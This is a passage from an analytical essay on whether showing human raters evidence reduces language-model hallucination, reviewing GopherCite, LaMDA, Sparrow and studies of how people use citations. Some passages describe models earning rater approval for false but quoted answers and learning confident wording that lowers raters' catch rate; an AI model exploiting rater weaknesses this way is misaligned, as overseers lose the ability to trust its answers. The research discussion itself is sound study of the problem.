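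As in OpenAI's comparison of WebGPT's versions, every version here had search results. The pass rate is more informative than WebGPT's 68%, which measured overall preference, because an answer passes here only if raters find it supported. The gains may understate what raters contributed, since the supervised version had learned only from answers that raters approved. Prompted Gopher, the natural baseline without rater feedback, scored 20.7%, far below 66.9%.

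However, the second version of prompted Gopher reached 42.1%, above the supervised version's first answers, without learning from any ratings. In this version, Gopher wrote only the answer, and software attached the sentences from the page whose wording was closest to the answer. The software also tried eight different search results and kept one with a close match. The two prompted versions differ in more than how the quote was chosen, but the doubled pass rate suggests that finding the right passage matters a great deal.

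Baselines on Natural Questions make the point more clearly. Menick and colleagues took the dataset's own reference answers and changed only the evidence beside them. The pass rate was 3.5% with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, 19.1% with the article's first sentence, 51.3% with the sentence closest in wording to the question and answer, and 83.5% with the paragraph a human annotator had chosen. Better evidence alone raised the pass rate by 80 points. Some of GopherCite's improvement could likewise come from better quotations for answers that were already right, which would help users but wouldn't reduce hallucination.

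Best-of-64 also benefits from better retrieval. Each of the 64 answers draws on a single search result, and the system cycles through the results, so choosing the best answer also means choosing the best page. The smaller gain from reinforcement learning, measured on first answers, is therefore the cleaner estimate of what the model learned from feedback.

Optimizing harder for the reward also had a downside on ELI5. After reinforcement learning, raters found fewer of the selected answers plausible as the reward model chose from more candidates.

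The comparisons separate the effect of feedback from that of retrieval, but they don't isolate the effect of letting raters check answers, because all of DeepMind's raters could see the quotations. Raters without quotations might also have taught the model to write better answers, and the published results can't show how much worse they would have done.

### Supported but false

Menick and colleagues also tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. One group of raters judged, as before, whether each answer was plausible and supported by its quotation, and 59.3% of the answers passed. Another group saw the answers without their quotations, next to the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and rated only 22.2% as both truthful and informative, compared with 54% for WebGPT.

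| | Supported and plausible | Truthful and informative | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, prompted to answer questions | not applicable | 21.2% | 31.0% | 82.2% |
| GopherCite, supervised, best-of-16 | 59.3% | 22.2% | 22.4% | 96.9% |

Citing evidence hardly changed the share of answers that were both truthful and informative. The share that were truthful fell by 8.6 points because GopherCite rarely avoided questions, and TruthfulQA counts replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful. About 10% of Gopher's answers were truthful but uninformative, compared with 0.2% of GopherCite's.

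These numbers also give a minimum for the gap between supported and true. Even if every truthful answer passed, 59.3 − 22.4 = 36.9% of all answers passed and were false. So at least 62% of the answers that passed were false. Since 77.6% of all answers were false, raters gave both ticks to at least about 48% of the false ones, even though every rater saw real quotations. The catch rate from the earlier calculation was therefore at most about 0.52.

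Two of the false answers show how this happened. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the drink that mentions its slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*, a novel in which firemen do that. Raters marked both answers as plausible and supported.

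Menick and colleagues report that the raters' comments suggest they could see that such claims weren't literally true. The instructions told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false, but the training data contained no cases like these, and the researchers' quality checks never revealed the problem. For these answers at least, the score didn't reflect what the raters knew. Better evidence would not have fixed this, because the fault was in what DeepMind asked and how raters understood it. Other questions in the dataset involve myths that some raters may have believed, and the published figures don't separate the two kinds.

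Clearer instructions would help only up to a point, because the format makes some true answers hard to support. To get credit for saying that Red Bull doesn't make wings grow, the model has to quote a page that states this, and hardly anyone would bother to write one. The true answer therefore fails for lack of usable evidence, while a rater can be persuaded to accept "wings" because it comes with a genuine quotation. Raising the penalty for failed answers would make this worse, since the true answer is more likely to fail.

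GopherCite did better when someone had written a rebuttal of a false claim. When asked what percentage of the brain people typically use, it answered "all of it" and quoted an article debunking the ten per cent myth. Unlike the literal reading of an advertising slogan, that myth is popular enough for people to have written rebuttals.

Menick and colleagues suggest letting the model argue from common sense as well as quotations. In the announcement, they also suggest letting it ask whether the user wants the literal truth or what is true in the world of the advertisement.

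TruthfulQA is designed to mislead models, so the gap on ordinary questions is probably much smaller, but nobody seems to have measured it. Filan asked Irving how many of the supported answers on Natural Questions and ELI5 were actually correct. Irving thought false ones were quite infrequent but said the team had not computed a good estimate. The announcement is less precise. It says participants found GopherCite's answers to factual questions correct about 80% of the time, but they had judged plausibility and support. Natural Questions comes with reference answers, so comparing GopherCite's answers with them would have been a reasonable start.

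A later experiment suggests that quoting can make a model more truthful if the source is good. In *Verifiable by Design*, Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024) trained a closed-book model, Llama 2, to prefer answers containing more text that appears verbatim in Wikipedia. No rater took part, and the reward did not depend on whether a claim was true or supported. The share of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA rose from 46.6% to 51.5%, though the model also became somewhat more likely to decline to answer. This modest gain came from imitating a reliable source, without anyone becoming better able to check claims. Such imitation could also account for some of the benefit in systems whose raters do check.

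### Declining to answer

GopherCite also outputs "I don't know" when the reward model scores its best answer below a set minimum. With the minimum set so that GopherCite attempts 70% of questions, the pass rate among attempted questions is above 90% on Natural Questions and above 80% on ELI5.

Out of 100 Natural Questions, GopherCite would normally give about 80 answers that pass and 20 that fail. If a threshold on the reward model's score limits it to attempting 70, and 90% of those pass, that makes 63 passes and 7 failures. The 30 questions it declines would have produced 17 passes and 13 failures. On ELI5, the same calculation gives about 11 passes and 19 failures among the declined questions. Declining 30% at random would have removed only about 6 failures on Natural Questions and 10 on ELI5. The threshold therefore removes roughly twice as many failures as chance would, but it also removes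 many answers that would have passed.

The reward model's scores rank answers to the same question, and they also help identify which questions the system answers badly. They identified those questions better than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer. The reward model had therefore learned the raters' judgments about support, at least in a system that shows it the evidence and trains it on the "supported" labels.

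GopherCite did not learn to abstain. Menick and colleagues trained it to always answer directly and added the abstention threshold afterwards. The reward model's scores helped identify poor answers, but during reinforcement learning the language model could improve its score only by giving a better answer, not by saying "I don't know". This fits the explanation that scoring rules encourage guessing, although DeepMind did not compare different rules. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) lists later work that builds abstention into the reward.

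The threshold also has the weakness of the ratings it is based on. It removes answers that look poorly supported, but the answer "wings" looks well supported. Menick and colleagues report the effect of abstention only on Natural Questions and ELI5, so it is unclear whether it would remove many false answers on TruthfulQA.

### Bad sources and claims that no quote can settle

GopherCite passes on whatever Google returns, including unreliable pages. In one randomly drawn example, the question was where wild-caught sockeye salmon comes from. GopherCite answered "the pristine, cold waters of the Pacific off the coast of Alaska", quoting a page that advertises "our sockeye salmon". Raters marked the answer both plausible and supported, although it was a seller's description of its own fish.

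Menick and colleagues rejected a list of trusted sites as a full solution, because even Wikipedia contains errors and no list would cover every topic. Like Nakano and colleagues, they worry about cherry-picked evidence, such as a single study that several others failed to replicate.

Recent systems still have trouble with sources. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, used a language model to grade about 760,000 citations from ten models with web search. The grader marked 30.6% as misrepresenting the cited page and 27.1% as coming from an unsuitable type of source, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Models that did well on one measure tended to do worse on the other. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources for 8.0% of its citations and misrepresented the source in 42.3%, while a Claude Haiku model chose unsuitable sources for 30.1% and misrepresented the source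 in 12.3%. Raters who judge only whether a quotation supports an answer, as DeepMind's did, would address misrepresentation but not the choice of unsuitable sources.

Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, describes more encouraging results from a test by NPR and NewsGuard using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Models may now do some of the source-checking that GopherCite left out.

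Relying on a short quotation also limits which claims GopherCite can support. Some conclusions need several pieces of evidence and an argument connecting them. Negative claims are even harder to support, since "No US President was ever an AI researcher" would require quoting the occupations of every president. Menick and colleagues think debate could solve this problem, because the claim would stand if an opposing model failed to find a counterexample. They don't think debate would be enough for statistical claims such as "less than 30% of Wikipedia articles about plants contain the word 'foam'", which require counting articles.

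Training a model to earn the "supported" mark discourages all such claims, including the true ones. This could exclude many true claims, because current systems are often right without adequate evidence. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a test by the company Oumi of the summaries that Google places above its search results. When Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, the summaries became more accurate, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Under their instructions, DeepMind's raters would have had to mark more than half of Gemini 3's correct answers as unsupported.

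## LaMDA and Sparrow: evidence in dialogue

Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Sparrow are chatbots from 2022 that look things up during a conversation. Supporting a conversation with evidence is harder than supporting a single answer, because many remarks need no evidence and the system has to decide when to search. Google's paid workers researched the model's replies and rewrote them, while DeepMind's paid workers chose the best of several replies.

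### Rewriting the model's replies

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with 137 billion parameters that drafts a reply from what it learned in training, then sends queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, and revises the draft using the results. In one example, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and the draft claimed that she had inspired the artist Miró, though he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions came in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim, and LaMDA replaced it with the fact that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement before turning to sculpture, and added a link.

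LaMDA learned to do this from crowdworkers, who read its replies and picked out claims that went beyond common sense. They researched those claims with the same tools the model would later use, rewrote the reply with well-sourced claims and added links to any web pages they had relied on. Google collected about 40,000 turns of conversation this way and trained LaMDA to reproduce the workers' queries and rewritten replies. If three workers all believed a claim, Google treated it as common knowledge and nobody looked it up, so a widely shared misconception could go uncorrected.

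### How much did retrieval add?

The main measure is groundedness: of the replies that make claims about the outside world, the share whose claims are supported by authoritative sources. Raters searched for those sources themselves, so a reply could count as grounded without citing anything. That makes groundedness a closer measure of truth than GopherCite's "supported" mark, which depended on a passage the system had picked.

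LaMDA's groundedness was 73.2%. Its citation accuracy, the share of replies needing a link to a source that had one, was 65%. But groundedness had already risen by ten points before Google added retrieval.

| Version | Grounded, out of replies that make claims | Supported claims, out of all replies | Unsupported claims, out of all replies (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any feedback | 57.9% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
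| After tuning for quality and safety | 67.9% | 50.5% | 23.9% |
| With retrieval added | 73.2% | 62.3% | 22.8% |

For the quality tuning, workers labelled replies as sensible, specific or interesting. Google trained the model to predict these labels and separate safety labels, then used the predictions to choose among candidate replies and select good conversations for further training. Google instructed quality raters to use their common sense and to mark a reply as not sensible if it seemed factually wrong, but the instructions didn't mention searching.

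This fits poorly with the rater-limited hypothesis, since feedback from people relying on common sense came with a larger gain than retrieval did. The raters may have caught the most blatant errors, leaving the harder ones for retrieval. Some of the gain may also not have come from spotting errors, because the safety labels covered misinformation and the extra training conversations may already have been more accurate. Still, the improvement was substantial despite the raters' limited knowledge.

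The table's last column shows that the number of replies with unsupported claims hardly changed when Google added retrieval, at 24 in every 100 before and 23 after. Retrieval mostly led LaMDA to state more facts that sources supported. Unsupported replies didn't fall much because the share of replies making any claim rose from about 74% to 85%. That share can be calculated from the first two measures, which count the same supported replies but divide by different totals.

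Thoppilan and colleagues also had crowdworkers reply to the test conversations, with and without the search tool. Workers with the tool made well-supported claims more often than those without it. LaMDA fell between the two groups, far behind the workers with the tool. The workers had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies, so they are a low standard for comparison. They were writing replies rather than rating them, but people who can't get facts right without searching probably can't reliably check someone else's facts without searching either. The result therefore supports the premise that raters miss errors when they have nothing to check against, but it doesn't show that those missed errors cause hallucination.

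### Correction by demonstration

A rater who only scores replies can mark one down for the false Miró claim, but training must still produce a better reply. LaMDA's workers wrote the better reply themselves, and the model learned by imitating it. This stage didn't reward lucky guesses or penalize falsehoods that were caught, so the calculation comparing the rewards for guessing and abstaining doesn't apply to it.

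LaMDA's retrieval training provides little evidence on whether better-informed scores would reduce hallucination. Workers with a search tool supplied good examples, and the model also received the search results, so either the examples or the results could account for the gain. Google collected another 9,000 turns labeled for whether a query or a rewrite was correct and used them to rank candidates, but Thoppilan and colleagues don't report what that scoring contributed.

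The method avoids the danger Schulman saw in demonstrating facts the model doesn't know. LaMDA had the search result in its input when it learned to produce the rewritten reply, so it was learning to copy a fact from a source. It didn't always manage this. In one conversation it correctly told a user that Yuri Gagarin never landed on the moon, and a few turns later said he had brought back moon rocks.

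### Four replies, two with evidence

Sparrow is closer to a test of the hypothesis because its raters' choices became a training reward. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) says that checking Sparrow's answers is difficult even for experts. DeepMind therefore asked raters the same two questions as for GopherCite, whether an answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it.

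In the main task, raters read a conversation and chose the best of four next replies. The model had written two without search results. For each of the other two, it had written a search query, received a fragment of up to 500 characters from a web page and replied with that fragment as context. Raters saw the fragment next to the reply. Their choice showed which reply was better and whether searching had been worthwhile.

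According to Glaese and colleagues, DeepMind collected 32,405 of these four-way comparisons. They were the largest group among the roughly 73,000 comparisons used for the reward model, and another 23,412 came from GopherCite. As with GopherCite, the reward model also learned to predict whether raters would mark a reply as both supported and plausible. A second reward model predicted whether a reply broke any of 23 rules, such as the rule against offering financial advice. To answer a user, Sparrow generates eight candidates, four without documents and four from different search results, and sends the one with the best combined score.

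In the four-way design, a rater can use a fragment quoted beside one reply to check the others. If a reply written without documents gives one date and a fragment beside another reply gives a different one, the rater has a reason to reject the first reply. This bears on the hypothesis because the rater has evidence that the model didn't have when it wrote the reply, a condition that WebGPT and GopherCite lacked. Glaese and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

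When choosing the best of three replies, two raters picked the same one 67% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 33% by chance.

### Support depends on when the system searches

The table compares versions of the system on turns where raters thought the reply needed evidence. The prompted versions had no training on feedback, the supervised versions imitated replies that raters had approved, and the versions in the last two rows add reinforcement learning. The final column multiplies the first two to estimate the share of replies needing evidence that both included it and passed.

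| Version | Supported and plausible, out of replies with evidence | Showed evidence when needed | Both (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 61% | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted, decides for itself when to search | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted, reward model picks from eight | 71% | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised, decides for itself when to search | 57% | 84% | 48% |
| Supervised, reward model picks from eight | 76% | 91% | 69% |
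| Reinforcement learning, reward model picks from two | 68% | 87% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward model picks from eight (Sparrow) | 78% | 84% | 66% |

Sparrow's 78% may exceed the 61% for the prompted model that always searches partly because the first column leaves out replies without evidence. A system that searches selectively can skip questions for which the search results are poor, but one that always searches must use whatever it finds. The prompted model that could choose whether to search reached 70% without any feedback, although its prompt was slightly different.

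In the final column, Sparrow's lead over the model that always searches shrinks from 17 points to about 5, and the supervised version with eight candidates scores higher than both. This column understates the performance of systems that choose when to search, because a reply without evidence isn't necessarily a failure. When Sparrow showed no evidence for a question that raters had thought needed it, about half the time they decided after reading the reply that it wasn't needed.

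Comparing the three versions that pick from eight candidates isolates the effect of training more fairly. They scored 71%, 76% and 78%, so feedback adds about seven points on top of selection. Glaese and colleagues based Sparrow's figure on only 220 replies, so its standard error is nearly three points and the two trained versions are too close to separate. As with GopherCite, the comparison can't show what effect the evidence had on the raters.

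### Checking whether the replies were true

DeepMind also measured factual accuracy directly, which was unusual for these early systems. Participants asked factual questions and follow-ups in 200 conversations, 100 with Sparrow and 100 with the prompted model without search. Some of the paper's authors then checked each claim against outside sources, ignoring any evidence the system had shown. They excluded replies with no checkable claims and replies they were unsure about.

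| | Prompted model without search | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Replies true or mostly true | 63% | 82% |
| Replies fully true | 44% | 63% |
| Participants who found the system trustworthy or very trustworthy | 54% | 69% |
| Participants who found it very trustworthy | 23% | 34% |

The share of false or mostly false replies therefore fell by half, from 37% to 18%. This substantial drop in hallucination, unlike the support rates, doesn't depend on whether a quotation persuaded anyone. But the study is small, and the authors were grading their own system. They could probably tell which replies came from Sparrow, since only Sparrow showed evidence. They also didn't grade helpfulness, so a short, cautious reply could score as well as a full one.

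The larger problem is that Sparrow had both search and training on feedback, while the other model had neither. DeepMind already had a prompted model with search, and used it in the support comparison. If DeepMind had fact-checked 100 of that model's conversations too, it could have split the 19-point gain into a part due to search and a part due to feedback and selection. This wouldn't have isolated the effect of the raters' access to evidence, but it would have shown how much of the gain that access could explain.

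Participants' trust rose by 15 points, close to the rise in accuracy. They may have noticed that Sparrow was right more often, or merely seeing the sources may have reassured them. Glaese and colleagues describe trust as a subjective measure, and they didn't test a version that showed evidence without being more accurate.

### Sparrow without search

DeepMind ran some other tests with search turned off, so the model had no documents to draw on but kept whatever it had learned from feedback. On MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, Sparrow did about as well as the prompted model. On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, both the supervised model and the one trained with reinforcement learning did better than the prompted model.

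This is some of the best evidence in the project for the rater-limited hypothesis. During reinforcement learning, the system decided at random whether to search, so the model also practised answering without documents. Its reward came partly from raters who had often seen evidence. The unchanged MMLU score suggests that the model gained no general knowledge, yet it became better at preferring true answers to popular myths. However, DeepMind had also trained it to follow rules against implausible statements and conspiracy theories, which could have had the same effect. Choosing from a list of answers is also easier than writing one without inventing anything. There was no version trained by raters who saw no evidence, so it's unclear whether showing them evidence mattered.

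Another test without search points to a problem that evidence didn't fix. BBQ is a dataset of questions about short scenarios involving people from different social groups, and some of the scenarios don't give enough information for an answer. The prompted model handled 87% of those questions correctly, but after reinforcement learning the figure fell to 65%, mainly because the model had become much less likely to say "I don't know". Missing documents can't be the cause, because the scenario alone shows that the question can't be answered. Raters choosing the best reply may well have favoured definite answers, as the scoring-rule explanation predicts.

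The same behavior occurs in conversation. Sparrow had been discussing a technique called IDA as an approach to AI safety when it was asked who invented it. Its search returned a page about the International Dyslexia Association, and it then named Ben Goertzel, a computer scientist whom the quoted fragment did not mention. Glaese and colleagues note that Sparrow often hallucinates when a search finds nothing useful. A rater could catch this error by noticing that the fragment was irrelevant.

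Raters could not detect other errors from the fragment alone. Sparrow answered that *A Midsummer Night's Dream* was the most performed Shakespeare play and had been staged 118 times, which matched the fragment. According to the full web page, that figure came from a sample of 1,000 productions.

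## Do people who are given evidence use it?

The WebGPT, GopherCite and Sparrow teams showed raters evidence, expecting them to penalise claims it didn't support. Votes from people using chatbots with web search suggest that this often doesn't happen. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a website where anyone could ask two anonymous chatbots with web search a question and vote for the better answer. The site collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks.

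The team modelled the votes with the formula that turns reward scores into preferences, adding terms for features of the answers. Longer answers and answers with more citations tended to win. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it. Each additional step on the study's normalised scale raised an answer's score by 0.29 for supporting citations and by 0.27 for irrelevant ones. An answer one step ahead on either measure has about a 57% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though they may have been too rare to show one.

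These are correlations, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. Surprisingly, answers citing Wikipedia tended to lose, perhaps because its articles are broad and not always current enough for the question. Still, if users routinely checked citations, irrelevant ones should help much less than supporting ones.

### Where the evidence gets lost

Users might vote this way because they don't read the cited pages, or because they misjudge whether the pages support the claim. They might also notice the problem but still prefer the answer because it is clear or complete. These failures affect different parts of the earlier threshold formula, in which abstaining is the better choice only when a claim's probability of being true is below 1 − (1 − a) / (q(1 + c)).

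The catch rate q depends on how often the rater reads the evidence:

q = r × q_read + (1 − r) × q_unread

Here r is the share of false claims for which the rater reads the evidence, and q_read and q_unread are the rates at which the rater catches false claims with and without reading it. Ignoring evidence lowers r, while misjudging it lowers q_read. Preferring an answer despite a known error leaves q unchanged but lowers the penalty c. If a rater notices the error and still gives the claim full credit, c = −1. Then q(1 + c) is zero, and answering beats abstaining however many errors the rater catches.

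### Evidence that nobody opens

Most people rarely open the sources behind an AI answer. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of web browsing by 900 US adults. The participants clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits where Google showed an AI summary. The count covers at most three sources per summary, and nobody had asked the participants to check anything.

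Checking seems to be more common, but still infrequent, when researchers ask people to judge an answer's accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants, without mentioning references. The students interacted most with ChatGPT's references, but hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is tiny, but a larger experiment had a similar result.

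In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, and for some participants the citations came at random from other people's questions. Participants checked a citation in only 9.8% of the answers that had any. Checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address, so they probably read the page itself even less often.

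Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. When people checked random citations, their trust averaged 7.55, no higher than the 7.73 for answers without citations. Checking may have removed the undeserved trust, or sceptical people may have been more likely to check.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) provide stronger causal evidence from a preregistered experiment with 4,927 US adults. They randomly assigned some participants to see AI search answers with reference links. The links increased trust and willingness to share the answer, even when they were broken or invented, and by as much as valid links did. If raters respond the same way, they could be less likely to catch a false claim when it has a citation they don't read than when it has no citation.

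The way an interface displays sources affects how much people explore them, so these low rates can change. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared four designs for people writing essays with an AI assistant. Participants hovered over source cards an average of 33 times when the cards were in a sidebar and 26 times when they were in a footer, significantly more than with the hover or collapsible-panel designs. Developers can therefore make raters more likely to read the evidence by changing how they display it.

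Raters who read citations and judged them correctly could also catch many errors. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examined citations attached to the key claim in answers from search-backed models. Where the answer was out of date, 27 of 33 citations (82%) failed to support the claim, compared with 6 of 694 (under 1%) where the answer was current. Only 33 citations came from outdated answers, but the result suggests that raters who skip the evidence miss a useful signal.

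### Evidence that people misjudge

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) excluded articles for which participants had opened little or none of the evidence, so its results show how well people judge evidence they do open. The remaining 162 people judged AI answers about conservation articles, and on average 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by a language model.

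The wrong answers were plausible. For example, one article reported that feeding predators elsewhere had cut nest predation from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer described the same feeding but gave the result as a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

Irons and colleagues report how often people were right (accuracy) and how often they accepted an answer (acceptance). Since 30% of the answers were wrong, accuracy minus acceptance equals 0.3(2q − 1), where q is the catch rate, or the share of wrong answers that people rejected. We can therefore calculate q from the two reported figures. The last column shows the threshold when abstaining earns nothing and a rejected claim loses one point. It accounts for true answers that people wrongly rejected.

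| Evidence shown | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Catch rate (calculated) | True answers rejected (calculated) | Threshold (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 0.74 | 9% | 0.37 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 0.81 | 16% | 0.47 |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 0.40 | 2% | Below zero |

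The three groups had similar overall accuracy and confidence, but the people who read explanations missed most of the wrong answers. Their feedback would train a model never to abstain under this scoring rule. However, the explanations were one-sided because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer. They had told participants that a different AI would assess whether the answer was correct.

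An earlier experiment included a group with no evidence, so it can show how much evidence helps. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) divided 80 crowdworkers into five groups and gave each person 20 claims written to be hard to verify. People were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with ten passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. They took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation.

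Because half the claims were false, the rate at which people rejected false claims minus the rate at which they rejected true ones equals twice their accuracy minus one. Passages increased this difference from 18 to 46 percentage points. In the threshold model, the expected reward for a true claim exceeds that for a false one by this difference multiplied by (1 + c), so evidence would make the advantage of being truthful about two and a half times as large. This is good support for the claim that evidence makes raters better judges, although they remained far from perfect.

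Some of the remaining mistakes came from missing evidence, since the passages lacked part of what people needed to check 18.5% of the claims. Others came from poor reasoning. For example, one participant found only a couple of tours in the articles but still accepted the false claim that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times.

When ChatGPT's explanations were wrong, people who read them judged only 35% of claims correctly, compared with 49% for people who saw no evidence. Showing passages beside the explanations raised accuracy to 43%, but this improvement was not significant, and people who saw only the passages reached 54%.

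Si and colleagues also tested a simple form of debate, similar to the one proposed in the WebGPT paper, by showing people ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim. Where a single explanation was wrong, seeing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56%. Where the single explanation was right, accuracy fell from 87% to 73%, partly because ChatGPT could invent a convincing case for the wrong side. Overall, people weren't significantly more accurate with debate than with passages.

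Confident wording can also hide errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer normally, cautiously or assertively, and asked crowdworkers to mark errors using Google or Wikipedia. The researchers also checked a sample carefully. If every factual error the crowdworkers marked was real, the rate at which they marked errors divided by the researchers' rate gives a rough upper limit on the share of errors they caught.

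| Style of answer | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by researchers | Highest possible catch rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.57 |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 0.09 |

At a catch rate of 0.09, abstaining could be the better choice only if the penalty for a caught falsehood were more than about 10 points. A model that learns to sound confident can lower the catch rate without becoming more accurate.

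It's unclear whether the crowdworkers misjudged what they found or never searched. Judging by their pay rates, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers and had to look for seven kinds of error, so they had little time for research.

Suppose a rater catches 21% of false claims without reading any evidence, as with the normal answers above, and 81% after reading it, as with the three paragraphs. A rater who reads the evidence for one claim in ten would catch 27% of false claims overall. To pass the 50% at which abstaining becomes worthwhile in the earlier example, the rater would have to read the evidence for about half the claims. The 21% and 81% figures come from different tasks, so this is only an illustration.

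### Errors that raters notice but forgive

Raters may also catch an error and prefer the answer anyway. Hosking and colleagues had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in answers and another group score the answers for overall quality, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. But the people who gave the scores had not marked errors, so they may have missed the factual ones.

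The crowdworkers who marked errors then gave an overall score. Their scores were more strongly related to almost every kind of error than the scores of those who did not mark errors, which suggests that making raters check before scoring raises the effective penalty c. WebGPT's full rating procedure also put checking before scoring, but raters could skip the detailed checks in most comparisons.

Raters' overall impression of an answer can also affect how they check it for errors. Crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues were more likely to mark an answer as factually false when it answered the wrong question, although being off topic doesn't make a statement untrue. Raters may therefore reject true claims in an answer that makes a poor impression, just as they may miss false claims in one that makes a good impression.

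In a frequently cited study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had annotators assess four search assistants on 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they accompanied. The assistants with less accurate citations seemed more helpful, with a correlation of −0.96 between citation accuracy and perceived helpfulness. This seems at first to show that raters forgive errors.

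| Assistant | Citations that support the sentence | Perceived helpfulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| Perplexity | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 |

However, the annotators rated helpfulness before they checked the citations, so their ratings can't show that people forgive errors they know about. There are also only four assistants, and their helpfulness scores differ by less than 0.3 points.

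The low rating for Bing Chat may have been fair. Liu and colleagues found that it often copied text closely from its sources, even when the text didn't answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it repeated material about biological evolution. Its citations were accurate, but a rater could reasonably prefer a more relevant answer.

The evidence that raters forgive errors is therefore weaker than the evidence that they don't read sources or misjudge them. GopherCite's "wings" answer may be an example of raters forgiving an error, though unclear instructions could also explain it. A direct test would measure how often raters still prefer an answer after marking one of its claims as false.

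### Do trained raters do better?

Most of these participants were ordinary users or crowdworkers with little training. WebGPT and GopherCite used screened, paid raters with detailed instructions, so one might expect those raters to check much better.

Trained annotators who have the source text can be very consistent. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) hired people with degrees in English, communications or related fields, at $25 an hour, to mark unsupported or contradictory passages in nearly 18,000 model answers. Two people checked each answer, with a third review where they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on whether there was any hallucination for 91.8% of answers, and their agreement on the exact passages was 78.8%.

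People given evidence could detect small discrepancies. One source recommended a 3D ultrasound between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy but said the best pictures came between 24 and 30 weeks. The model gave the wider range for the best pictures, and the annotation marks this as a conflict.

About 43% of the answers contained a hallucination, so two people marking answers at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. Correcting for this gives an agreement score of roughly 0.83, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the annotators missed hallucinations independently and raised no false alarms, a catch rate of about 0.89 would produce the observed disagreement. That rate is probably optimistic, because two people can overlook the same subtle error. The annotators were also judging whether the source supported each statement, so they marked some statements that may have been true but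 that the source didn't mention. At a catch rate of 0.89, with a one-point penalty and no credit for abstaining, the confidence threshold for answering would be about 0.44.

Passing a qualification test doesn't guarantee such consistency. In *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022), qualified crowdworkers earning about $12 an hour checked summaries for factual errors, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.53. Agreement was 0.56 for information that wasn't in the source but 0.19 for errors that misrepresented the source. The remaining paraphrasing mistakes in WebGPT's answers were of this harder kind.

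The two projects used different texts as well as different annotators, so the gap in agreement doesn't isolate the effect of training. Hosking and colleagues offer a closer comparison, because their crowdworkers and researchers judged answers from the same set. The researchers found factual errors in the normal answers at nearly five times the rate the crowdworkers did. But the researchers knew what they were studying, and their judgments served as the standard, so this comparison may also overstate the benefit of expertise.

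RAGTruth's annotators also had an easier job than WebGPT's raters. They compared an answer with a supplied text and marked specific errors, while WebGPT's raters had to reach one overall verdict. Their high agreement on this narrower task is evidence only that people can catch errors.

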